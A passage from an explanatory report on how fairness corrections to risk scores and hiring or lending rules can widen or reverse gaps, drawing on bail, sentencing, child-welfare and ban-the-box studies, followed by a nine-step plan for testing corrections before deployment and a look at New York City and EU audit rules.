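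The company behind the hospital software described earlier said in its defence that its score was only one of many things doctors consider. But Albright (2024) argues in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommendations change decisions even when officials have plenty of other information.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

Kentucky's law changed the recommendations but not the scoring formula, so Albright could estimate the recommendations' effect by comparing defendants who received one with high-risk defendants who did not. The recommendation raised the share of defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores about equally. Afterwards, white defendants with these scores were 10 points more likely than Black defendants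 to avoid money bail, although both groups had the same recommendation.

If the recommendation alone had decided bail, the racial gap among all defendants would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Both groups benefited from the reform, but the gap between them widened. The legislature wanted to reduce the cost of jailing people, not to narrow a racial gap, so the case shows how officials can divide a reform's benefits unequally rather than how a fairness correction failed.

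Most of the racial difference arose because judges responded differently to the law. When Albright accounted for each judge's response separately, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Suppose a rural judge sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants, a city judge sees 300 of each, and both release 30% of each group without money bail. After the law, the rural judge releases 50% of each group without money bail and the city judge releases 35%. Each judge still treats the two groups the same, but the overall rates are now 46% for white defendants and 39% for Black defendants.

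Kentucky elects its judges, and voters can see a judge's mistake only when someone who was released then commits a crime. A recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature. Albright suggests that it may offer less protection in racially mixed counties, where the public may scrutinise leniency more closely. The evidence for this is indirect. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to recommendations, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for whether a county was rural. The 2025 version of Albright's paper also lowers the estimated effect on borderline cases from about 50% to between 30% and 40%, and leaves the racial comparison out of its main results.

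### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with the aim of diverting many low-risk offenders from jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the score recommended for diversion. The study detected no statewide change in racial sentencing gaps, but it could not rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

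Among the half of judges whose decisions responded most to the score, however, Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to white defendants'. Their relative chance of incarceration also rose by about 4 percentage points, though the second estimate is less certain. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high scores. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than white defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

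However, judges' discretion reduced the effect of risk scores on young defendants. Defendants under 23 reoffend more often than older ones, so they tend to get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It actually rose by 4 points.

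Removing the judges' discretion would not reliably have narrowed the racial gap. In four simulations of full compliance, the change in Black defendants' relative chance of incarceration ranged from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 3.4 points, depending partly on the sentences assigned to low-risk offenders. None of these changes was clearly different from zero. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac describe the main benefit of strict adherence as less incarceration and the main drawback as longer sentences for young people.

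The judges' response to the score also faded after its first two years, so an evaluation soon after launch would have overstated its later effect on sentences.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who receive reports of child abuse or neglect decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records that include past contact with child welfare, criminal history and, in the first version, use of public assistance. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares two years of the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the score had decided alone. The workers' investigation rate was 9 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, while the difference would have been 20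 points under the score alone.

Interviews suggest that the workers narrowed the gap by considering the whole report and allowing for things the score handled badly. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked a parent's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, reasoning that a prison term ten years earlier was irrelevant to the child's present situation. Where policing has been unequal, discounting old convictions will tend to help Black families more.

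The score-only rule is hypothetical, since the county has never let the tool decide by itself. A smaller gap is not necessarily better for children, because an investigation can harm a family or bring it help, and some of the difference in rates may reflect a difference in need. The score predicted the outcomes it was trained on, repeat reports and foster care placements, better than the workers did. But Cheng and colleagues found that the workers had other goals, so accuracy on those outcomes is a poor test of their decisions.

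The score also seems to have improved on workers' unaided judgement. In an article accepted for publication in May 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues used the tool's introduction as a natural experiment and found that the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and in removals from home. Their analysis of errors suggests that children in both groups benefited. Together, the two studies indicate that workers with the score produced a smaller racial gap than workers or the score would have produced alone.

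That balance could change as staff turn over. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), less experienced screeners follow the score more closely than those who made such decisions before the tool existed. The study found no evidence that the effect of experience differed by the child's race. But if experienced workers leave and their replacements defer to the score, decisions will move towards the score-only rule, which has a larger gap.

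### Why discretion narrows some gaps and widens others

Kentucky's judges produced a wider gap than either the recommendation alone or their own earlier decisions, while Allegheny County's screeners produced a narrower gap than both of these baselines. The choice of baseline therefore does not explain the difference between the two places.

One likely explanation is the information behind the overrides. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes bail judges who overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. When they used their discretion, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely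 to overreact to striking events. Allegheny's screeners likewise had the details of each report, while much of the variation in Kentucky depended on which judge a defendant faced.

Officials' aims and incentives matter too. Virginia's judges protected young defendants because they thought youth deserved mercy, whatever the risk. An elected judge may fear a newspaper story about a released defendant. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) adds that relying on a score that misrepresents risk can damage a judge's legitimacy. A judge with such worries could be stricter or more lenient than the score implies. None of these studies varied information, aims and incentives separately, so they cannot show which matters most.

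### Guessing at hidden information

An employer who cannot observe something about an applicant may infer it from the applicant's group, which economists call statistical discrimination. This differs from prejudice in Rambachan and Roth's sense, because the employer may not dislike the group and may treat its members equally once the missing fact is known. An applicant who does not fit the generalisation is still affected in the same way as by prejudice.

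"Ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, created a large test of this behaviour. Employers can usually still check for a record later. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 10 in group A and 30 in group B have a record. The employer interviews anyone whose chance of having a record is below 20%.

| | Group A interviewed | Group B interviewed |
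|---|---|---|
| The form asks about records | 90 | 70 |
| The form does not ask | 100 | 0 |

Under the law, the ten people in group A who have records get interviews, but 70 people in group B who have no records lose theirs. Unlike a group-blind model, the employer sees or guesses each applicant's group, and gives it more weight when records are hidden.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. Employers that asked about criminal records called back applicants without one 63% more often than applicants with one, so the laws addressed a real barrier. But at the companies that had to remove the question, white applicants' advantage in callbacks over similar Black applicants grew from 7% to 43%. Agan and Starr think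 the best explanation is that employers overestimated the racial difference in conviction rates. If so, employers treated even the average Black applicant worse than actual conviction rates would justify. The French trial of anonymous CVs, described earlier, also widened a gap by hiding information.

The evidence on employment is weaker than the evidence on callbacks. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, compared places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times and estimated that the laws reduced the employment rate of young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser (2024), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how the laws had been coded. The estimate from the survey behind the main result barely changed, but a second, much larger survey no longer showed a clear effect.

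*Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (Craigie 2020) found that the laws helped people with convictions get public-sector jobs, and found no sign of discrimination against young, low-skilled minority men. The results may differ partly because many of the laws cover only public employers, who may be less inclined to guess which applicants have a record or less free to act on a guess. The experiment is good evidence that some private employers used race as a substitute for the missing record, but it remains uncertain whether overall employment fell.

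Giving decision-makers information can reduce the guessing that may occur when it is hidden. Stevenson and Doleac note that a risk score might help Black defendants if judges would otherwise use race to judge risk. They found no such improvement in Virginia, perhaps because judges continued to treat defendants with the same score differently.

### Fair rankings shown to biased employers

A hiring website can correct the order in which it lists candidates, but the employer still chooses among them. Suppose a site raises the number of women among the first ten candidates from two to five. If employers choose at random from those ten, women's share of hires rises from 20% to 50%. If employers are three times as likely to pick any given man as any given woman, women's share rises from 8% (2/26) to 25% (5/20), a gain of about 17 percentage points instead of 30.

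In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) asked participants to hire from ranked lists based on profiles from TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. Fairer rankings generally led participants to choose more candidates from the underrepresented group, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles. The participants were not hiring for themselves, so real employers, who bear the consequences of a bad choice, might respond differently.

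### Employers who discount a corrected admission

An unprejudiced employer can also weaken a correction. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2019) models a college that admits students based on an exam and an employer that hires its graduates based on their grades. The employer also knows the college's admission rule and each graduate's group, and rationally uses this information to estimate how qualified each graduate is.

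Suppose the college used to admit 50 students from group B, 80% of them highly able, the same share as among its students from group A. It now lowers its admission standard for group B and admits 100, 60% of them highly able. Highly able students have a 70% chance of getting good grades, and other students have a 30% chance. The employer hires anyone with at least a 55% chance of being highly able.

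| Graduate | Chance of being highly able | Hired? |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, good grades | 90% | Yes |
| Group A, poor grades | 63% | Yes |
| Group B after the correction, good grades | 78% | Yes |
| Group B after the correction, poor grades | 39% | No |

Before the correction, the employer hired all 50 graduates from group B, whatever their grades. The college now admits twice as many students from the group, but the employer hires only 54 of the 100, a gain of four jobs. Of the 50 students who would have been admitted without the correction, 19 can expect to lose the job they would have had, because admission is now weaker evidence of ability.

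If the college stopped reporting grades, the employer would estimate the same 60% chance for every graduate in group B and would hire them all. Kannan and colleagues prove that a college can achieve equal opportunity all the way through hiring by withholding grades, and that under reasonable conditions it cannot if its grades carry any information. But the college must also set its admission bar correctly. Without grades, an employer that required a 70% chance would hire every graduate from group A and none from group B. Withholding grades also deprives the strongest students of a way to prove themselves.

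### Firms that learn less about applicants

A fairness requirement can also change how much a firm spends on telling applicants apart. Suppose better data would cost a lender $60,000. With one threshold for everyone, the data would add $100,000 to its profit before that cost, so the lender buys the data and approves 80% of reliable applicants in group A and 70% in group B. Under equal opportunity, the lender must give up some of the profit from better predictions, and the data would add only $40,000. The lender does not buy the data, and its cruder model approves 65% of reliable applicants in each group. This closes the gap but leaves group B worse off, because its reliable applicants are approved less often than they were under the single threshold.

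Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) prove in *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* that equal opportunity and similar requirements can leave everyone worse off than a law that makes firms apply the same rule to everyone would, including the group the requirements are meant to protect. This happens when mistakes are costly, which is also when accurate predictions would be most valuable.

The result depends on how the requirement changes the value to the lender of information about borrowers. A lender that must approve more people from group B could have a stronger reason to find out which of them will repay, since it loses money on each added borrower who defaults. Fu and colleagues show that the requirement can instead weaken that reason, but their model does not measure how much real lenders spend on data or how regulation changes that spending.

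## Testing for a reversal before deployment

A correction can fail at any point between the training data and a decision's effect on people, so no single test catches every failure. The nine steps below begin with quick checks on paper and end with a trial on real cases. An organisation that finds a reversal early can change or drop the correction before it harms anyone.

### 1. Fix the outcome, baseline, horizon and groups in writing

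Before testing a corrected rule, the analyst writes down what would count as harm. A bank might write, "The new rule must not lower the share of disabled applicants who get a loan, or raise the share who default within two years, compared with the current rule." Because the bank has specified the outcomes, baseline, time horizon and group in advance, it can't later choose whichever measure happened to improve.

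The choice of which outcome to measure can determine whether a correction appears to help or hurt the disadvantaged group. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations by D'Amour and colleagues of a lender that follows equal opportunity. Compared with a lender that only maximised profit, this lender gave the disadvantaged group many more loans but widened the gap in credit scores.

One way to choose the outcome is to start from an inequality in the world instead of an error in a model. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) calls this "impact remediation". In its example, a hiring committee finds that too few women apply and chooses which career fairs to attend so that more do. The definition requires the gap to shrink because the disadvantaged group's outcomes improve, which rules out levelling down.

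A written plan cannot protect groups that nobody thought to include, such as parents in Amsterdam. If the chosen outcome is a poor measure of people's welfare, every later test will share that flaw.

### 2. Report each group's level as well as the gap

The analyst reports each group's rate under both rules, along with the number of people used to calculate it. This makes it possible to detect levelling down, and also a change in the gap's direction if the gap is recorded as a positive or negative number rather than an absolute value.

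The number of reliable applicants from each group in each period matters because equal approval rates in every period can produce unequal rates overall, as Srinivasan points out. Suppose a lender approves 50% of reliable applicants in each group in a bad year and 90% in a good year. If group A has 100 reliable applicants in the bad year and 300 in the good one, the lender approves 320 of 400, or 80%. If group B has 300 in the bad year and 100 in the good one, it approves 240 of 400, or 60%. The lender satisfies equal opportunity in each year, but over the two years a reliable applicant from group B is much less likely to get a loan than one from group A.

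Group totals do not show which members gained and which lost.

### 3. List who is newly selected and newly dropped

To test for a reversal, the analyst applies the original and corrected rules to the same applicants and compares the decisions person by person. In an invented example, a correction raises the number of loans to group B from 300 to 320.

| Members of group B | Gain a loan | Lose a loan | Net change |
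|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 55 | 5 | +50 |
| Women aged 40 or over | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Men under 40 | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| Men aged 40 or over | 10 | 15 | −5 |

A list of the applicants whose outcomes change under the correction can show, for example, that a group gains 20 loans overall while older women in it lose 30. The list also reveals masked candidates, who lose out because they resemble members of the other group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness made certain subgroups significantly worse off.

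Some of this movement is random, since retraining the uncorrected model with a different random seed will also change some decisions. The analyst should count those changes and look for losses that clearly exceed them. The list cannot show whether the people who lost loans would have repaid, or whether the new borrowers will be better off.

### 4. Trace the labels and bound the missing outcomes

For each training label, the analyst diagrams how it entered the records. In Amsterdam, the path ran from an application to a caseworker's suspicion, then to an investigation and an investigator's judgement. The diagram shows where someone's prejudice could have affected the label and where people dropped out before anyone recorded an outcome.

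The analyst can then calculate the highest and lowest rates that the missing outcomes allow. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses this method in a trial of a pretrial risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there either release a defendant on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require a cash bond. The table covers the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score.

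| Judge's decision | Missed court | Did not miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 218 | 487 |
| Cash bond | 58 | 180 |

If the judge had released all of these defendants on a signature bond, between 276 (29%) and 456 (48%) of them would have missed court, assuming that requiring cash never causes anyone to miss court. Under that assumption, the 58 who missed court despite a cash bond would also have missed it on a signature bond. Nobody knows whether the other 180 would have, so the lower total counts none of them and the higher total counts them all.

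The bounds are 19 percentage points apart because that is the share of people whose outcome is unknown. For a bank that has refused 60% of a group, the range is 60 points wide. If two groups' ranges overlap, the records alone cannot show which group has the higher rate.

If we also assume that defendants with cash bonds would have missed court at most twice as often as those with signature bonds, the upper bound falls to 39%. The lower bound depends on the assumption that cash bonds never cause missed hearings or new crimes, but Imai and colleagues note that the strain of raising bail money might do so. Without that assumption, the lower bound falls to 23%.

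Bounds prevent overconfidence about missing outcomes, but they do not reveal errors in recorded outcomes, such as an investigator's biased finding of fraud.

### 5. Re-test on the applicants expected in use

A model can pass a test because the test cases contain an unusual mix of people. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 20% of people who moved recently and 5% of everyone else. In the test data, half of each group moved recently, so the model wrongly flags 12.5% of both groups. Among new applicants, 30% of group A and 80% of group B moved recently. The same model then wrongly flags 9.5% of group A and 17% of group B.

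To find such a gap in advance, the analyst weights the test cases so that their mix matches recent applications. Group B's recent movers would count 1.6 times each (80% ÷ 50%) and its other members 0.4 times. This requires data on the new applicants' characteristics but not their outcomes. The analyst should also repeat the test at the base rate expected in use, which in Amsterdam was probably far below the training data's 50%.

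Weighting fails if some of the new applicants resemble nobody in the test data. It also fails if the same characteristics now go with different behaviour, for example because a housing shortage forces honest people to move more often.

### 6. Estimate whom a favourable decision helps

Risk scores usually predict what will happen if nobody intervenes. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a decision-maker also needs to know what the intervention would change. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of being arrested again if the judge does not require bail. Bail would reduce the first defendant's chance to 10% but raise the second's to 45%, perhaps because they would lose their job while in jail. A risk score treats the two alike. If a new arrest does five times as much harm as imposing bail, bail is worthwhile only when it reduces the risk by more than 20 percentage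 points, so the judge should require it only from the first defendant.

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, use estimates of this kind to forecast what a fairness correction would do to long-term unemployment. Several countries' employment services score people's risk of staying unemployed, and some use the scores to decide whom to help first. For each group, the forecast is

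future rate = sum over all types of person and all programmes of (share of the group that is this type × chance that the new rule gives this type the programme × past rate for this type in that programme)

In a hypothetical example, an agency has 750 training places for 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Half the women and a quarter of the men are at high risk of long-term unemployment. Training lowers that risk from 60% to 45% for the high-risk group, and from 30% to 25% for everyone else.

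| Who gets the places | Women unemployed long-term | Men unemployed long-term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45.0% | 37.5% | 7.5 points |
| Everyone at high risk | 37.5% | 33.8% | 3.8 points |
| 375 women and 375 men, highest risk first | 39.4% | 33.1% | 6.3 points |

Equal numbers of places look fairer, but they move 125 places from high-risk women to low-risk men, who benefit less.

Zezulka and Genin found the same pattern in a simulation using records of 32,148 people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. For these results, the simulated agency helped the people with the highest scores first and gave each the most effective programme that still had room.

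| Rule | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Uncorrected scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Uncorrected scores, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Equal opportunity, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

Under every rule, women do better than they actually did, so the equal-opportunity correction is a reversal only because it widens the gap by 0.2 points. That increase may not be real, since the study does not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects. The two rules differ by much more when there are more places.

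The study also found that vocational and computer courses reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by two to three points. An agency that equalised places between groups without distinguishing between programmes could therefore give a group more places and leave it worse off.

These forecasts assume that the records include everything that influenced both the caseworkers' choices and the outcomes. In a Utah trial, for example, among defendants whom a risk tool recommended releasing without bail, police rearrested or cited 9.8% of those whom judges released and 14.0% of those who had to post bail. These raw rates could differ because requiring bail raised the risk or because judges required it from riskier people. The forecasts also assume that a programme works equally well when more people attend.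 That assumption fails if the programme only moves participants ahead of other jobseekers.

### 7. Simulate several rounds under rival assumptions

A correction's effect can change sign after the first round of lending. Suppose a correction gives loans to people with a 60% chance of repaying, who gain 75 credit-score points if they repay and lose 150 if they default. The bank lends again only to those who repaid. The table shows the average total change in credit score per borrower under two assumptions about how repaying one loan affects the chance of repaying the next.

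| Rounds | Chance stays at 60% | Chance rises by 10 points after each repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15.0 | −15.0 |
| 2 | −24.0 | −10.5 |
| 3 | −29.4 | +2.1 |

After three rounds, the correction helps these borrowers if each repayment raises the chance by more than about 9.4 percentage points. The analyst should report that figure so the bank can compare it with its customers' records.

Most simulations have many uncertain assumptions. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that simulates each combination of design choices and assumptions many times, then ranks the choices and assumptions by their influence on long-term fairness. It repeats each simulation until it can estimate average unfairness to within 5%, with 95% confidence. If the standard deviation of the results is half their average, that takes about 385 runs, since (1.96 × 0.5/0.05)² = 384.2. The ranking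 is meant to show which assumptions deserve more research or monitoring, so the simulation does not have to predict the future exactly.

A simulation needs to include people who stop applying. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* (Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues) models applicants who give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how a lender treats their peers. In *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), people also apply more often after their group receives loans. Its simulated lender learned to approve creditworthy men and women at almost equal rates, but men started out wealthier and applied more. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%.

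| Lender's aim | Final wealth gap | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.5 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Profit and a small wealth gap | 46.5 | 4.9 |

Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should aim for equal outcomes instead of equal decisions. That conclusion is more likely in their model because borrowers who default lose no wealth, so extra lending cannot make anyone poorer. In the simulations Srinivasan describes, default lowers credit scores, and equal opportunity widened the credit gap. A bank that ran only one of these simulations could credit or blame a fairness rule for a result that came from how the simulation treats default.

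Simulation can detect feedback that a one-round test misses, but only if the analyst has thought to include it.

### 8. Run the model silently on live cases

In a silent run, the model scores real cases as they arrive, but staff do not see the scores and decide as before. This can reveal faulty data feeds, a threshold that selects too many people and an unexpected mix of applicants. Evaluators can also compare the model directly with staff decisions on the same cases. Amsterdam could no longer make this comparison once its model replaced the caseworkers' first check.

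Amsterdam tested its first model without consequences for applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated those it flagged. If a change in the applicants caused the reversal, a similar run of the reweighted model on new applications might have revealed it before the live pilot did.

An organisation that checks only flagged cases cannot tell whom the model missed, so it should also check a random sample of unflagged cases, without telling the checkers which are which. A silent run still cannot show how officials or applicants will react to the model, because it has no effect on them.

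### 9. Randomise a small pilot

A randomised pilot tests those reactions. The organisation applies the corrected rule to a random share of cases and the old rule to the rest, then compares outcomes by group. In Dane County, the judge received the risk score only when the case number was even.

Before starting, the analyst calculates how many people the pilot needs. Suppose it must distinguish a wrongful-flag rate of 14% in one group from 18% in another, roughly the false positive shares of Amsterdam's first model. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large if it exists. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, so each group needs

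(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ (0.18 − 0.14)² ≈ 1,300 people

Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 people. With 800 in each group, it would have had only about a 59% chance of detecting this four-point difference. Halving the difference, to 15% against 17%, raises the required sample to about 5,300 people per group.

Testing whether a correction changes the gap requires even more people, because the analyst must compare two groups under two rules. The pilot would need about 2,600 people in each of the four combinations of group and rule, or about 10,500 in total, to detect that a correction closes a four-point gap.

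The Wisconsin trial illustrates the problem, although it tested how a risk score, rather than a fairness correction, affected gaps in judges' decisions. In preliminary data from 1,891 cases, the overall share of defendants who had to post a cash bond barely changed, from 25.2% without the score to 25.6% with it, but the results for women and men moved in opposite directions.

| Required to post a cash bond | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
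|---|---|---|
| Women | 41 of 196 (20.9%) | 33 of 204 (16.2%) |
| Men | 197 of 747 (26.4%) | 210 of 744 (28.2%) |
| Gap | 5.5 points | 12.0 points |

The gap more than doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a decrease of 2 points to an increase of 15. Imai and colleagues found a statistically significant increase in some categories when they compared men and women with similar estimated risk. They found no clear effect on racial gaps among men, and the trial included too few women to study racial gaps among them.

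The Utah trial was larger, with 9,855 cases. Judges released 18% of defendants without bail when they did not see the score and 24% when they did. A trial of that size is more likely to detect how such a change affects each group.

The organisation also needs a stopping rule, such as ending the pilot if the corrected rule wrongly flags significantly more of the disadvantaged group than the old rule does. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. Four checks at the 5% significance level have about a 13% chance of producing at least one false alarm, while four at the 1.25% level keep that chance below 5%. An organisation that worries more about harm than about abandoning a good correction might accept the higher risk of a false alarm.

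### Wrong models, guessed groups and slow effects

The early steps rely on models of how people respond, and those models may be wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who knows people's response in enough detail can train a nearly optimal model entirely in simulation. Developers rarely have that knowledge about a new correction before a pilot.

Many organisations also lack data on group membership and guess it from names or addresses. Suppose two equally large groups have true wrongful-flag rates of 14% and 18%, and the guess is wrong for a random 20% of each. The measured rates are then 14.8% and 17.2%, so the gap looks like 2.4 points instead of 4. Detecting it takes about 3,700 people per group instead of 1,300. If the errors are not random, the measured gap can have the wrong sign, as could happen when the analyst guesses a person's group from an address that the model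 also uses to set the score.

Pilots expose real people to a rule that may harm them. Using an untested rule on everyone exposes more people, and the old rule may be harmful too, but someone wrongly investigated during a pilot is still harmed. An organisation can limit the harm by starting with decisions that are easy to undo and having a person check each unfavourable one.

A short trial also misses slow effects. The preliminary Wisconsin data cover 12 months for each defendant, but a loan default may take two years to appear, and changes in people's education or skills may take longer. Zezulka and Genin therefore recommend designing systems so that they can be evaluated after launch, for example by continuing to randomise some decisions.

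### What audit rules require

Since July 2023, New York City has required a bias audit before an employer uses certain automated tools to screen candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates, or scoring rates for tools that give scores, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get an "impact ratio". The employer must publish a summary but does not have to reach any particular ratio.

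Such an audit could make levelling down look like progress. In the earlier bank example, approvals fell from 300 and 500 to 270 and 320. If a hiring tool had the same numbers, its impact ratio would improve from 0.60 to 0.84 even though it selected fewer people from both groups. A reader could notice the loss by comparing the selection rates in successive audits, but the law does not require the auditor to make that comparison. The audit also does not cover whether the tool rejected qualified people or what happened to those it selected.

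The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias and monitor their systems in use. Public bodies and lenders will have to assess the risks to people's rights before using such systems. An organisation could meet these duties by following several of the nine steps, but the Act does not specifically require a comparison with the old rule or a randomised pilot. Organisations may still face pressure under EU discrimination law to compare the new rule with the old one. Zezulka and Genin note that whether an algorithm worsens an existing inequality is becoming a central test under that law. An organisation needs a baseline to determine this.
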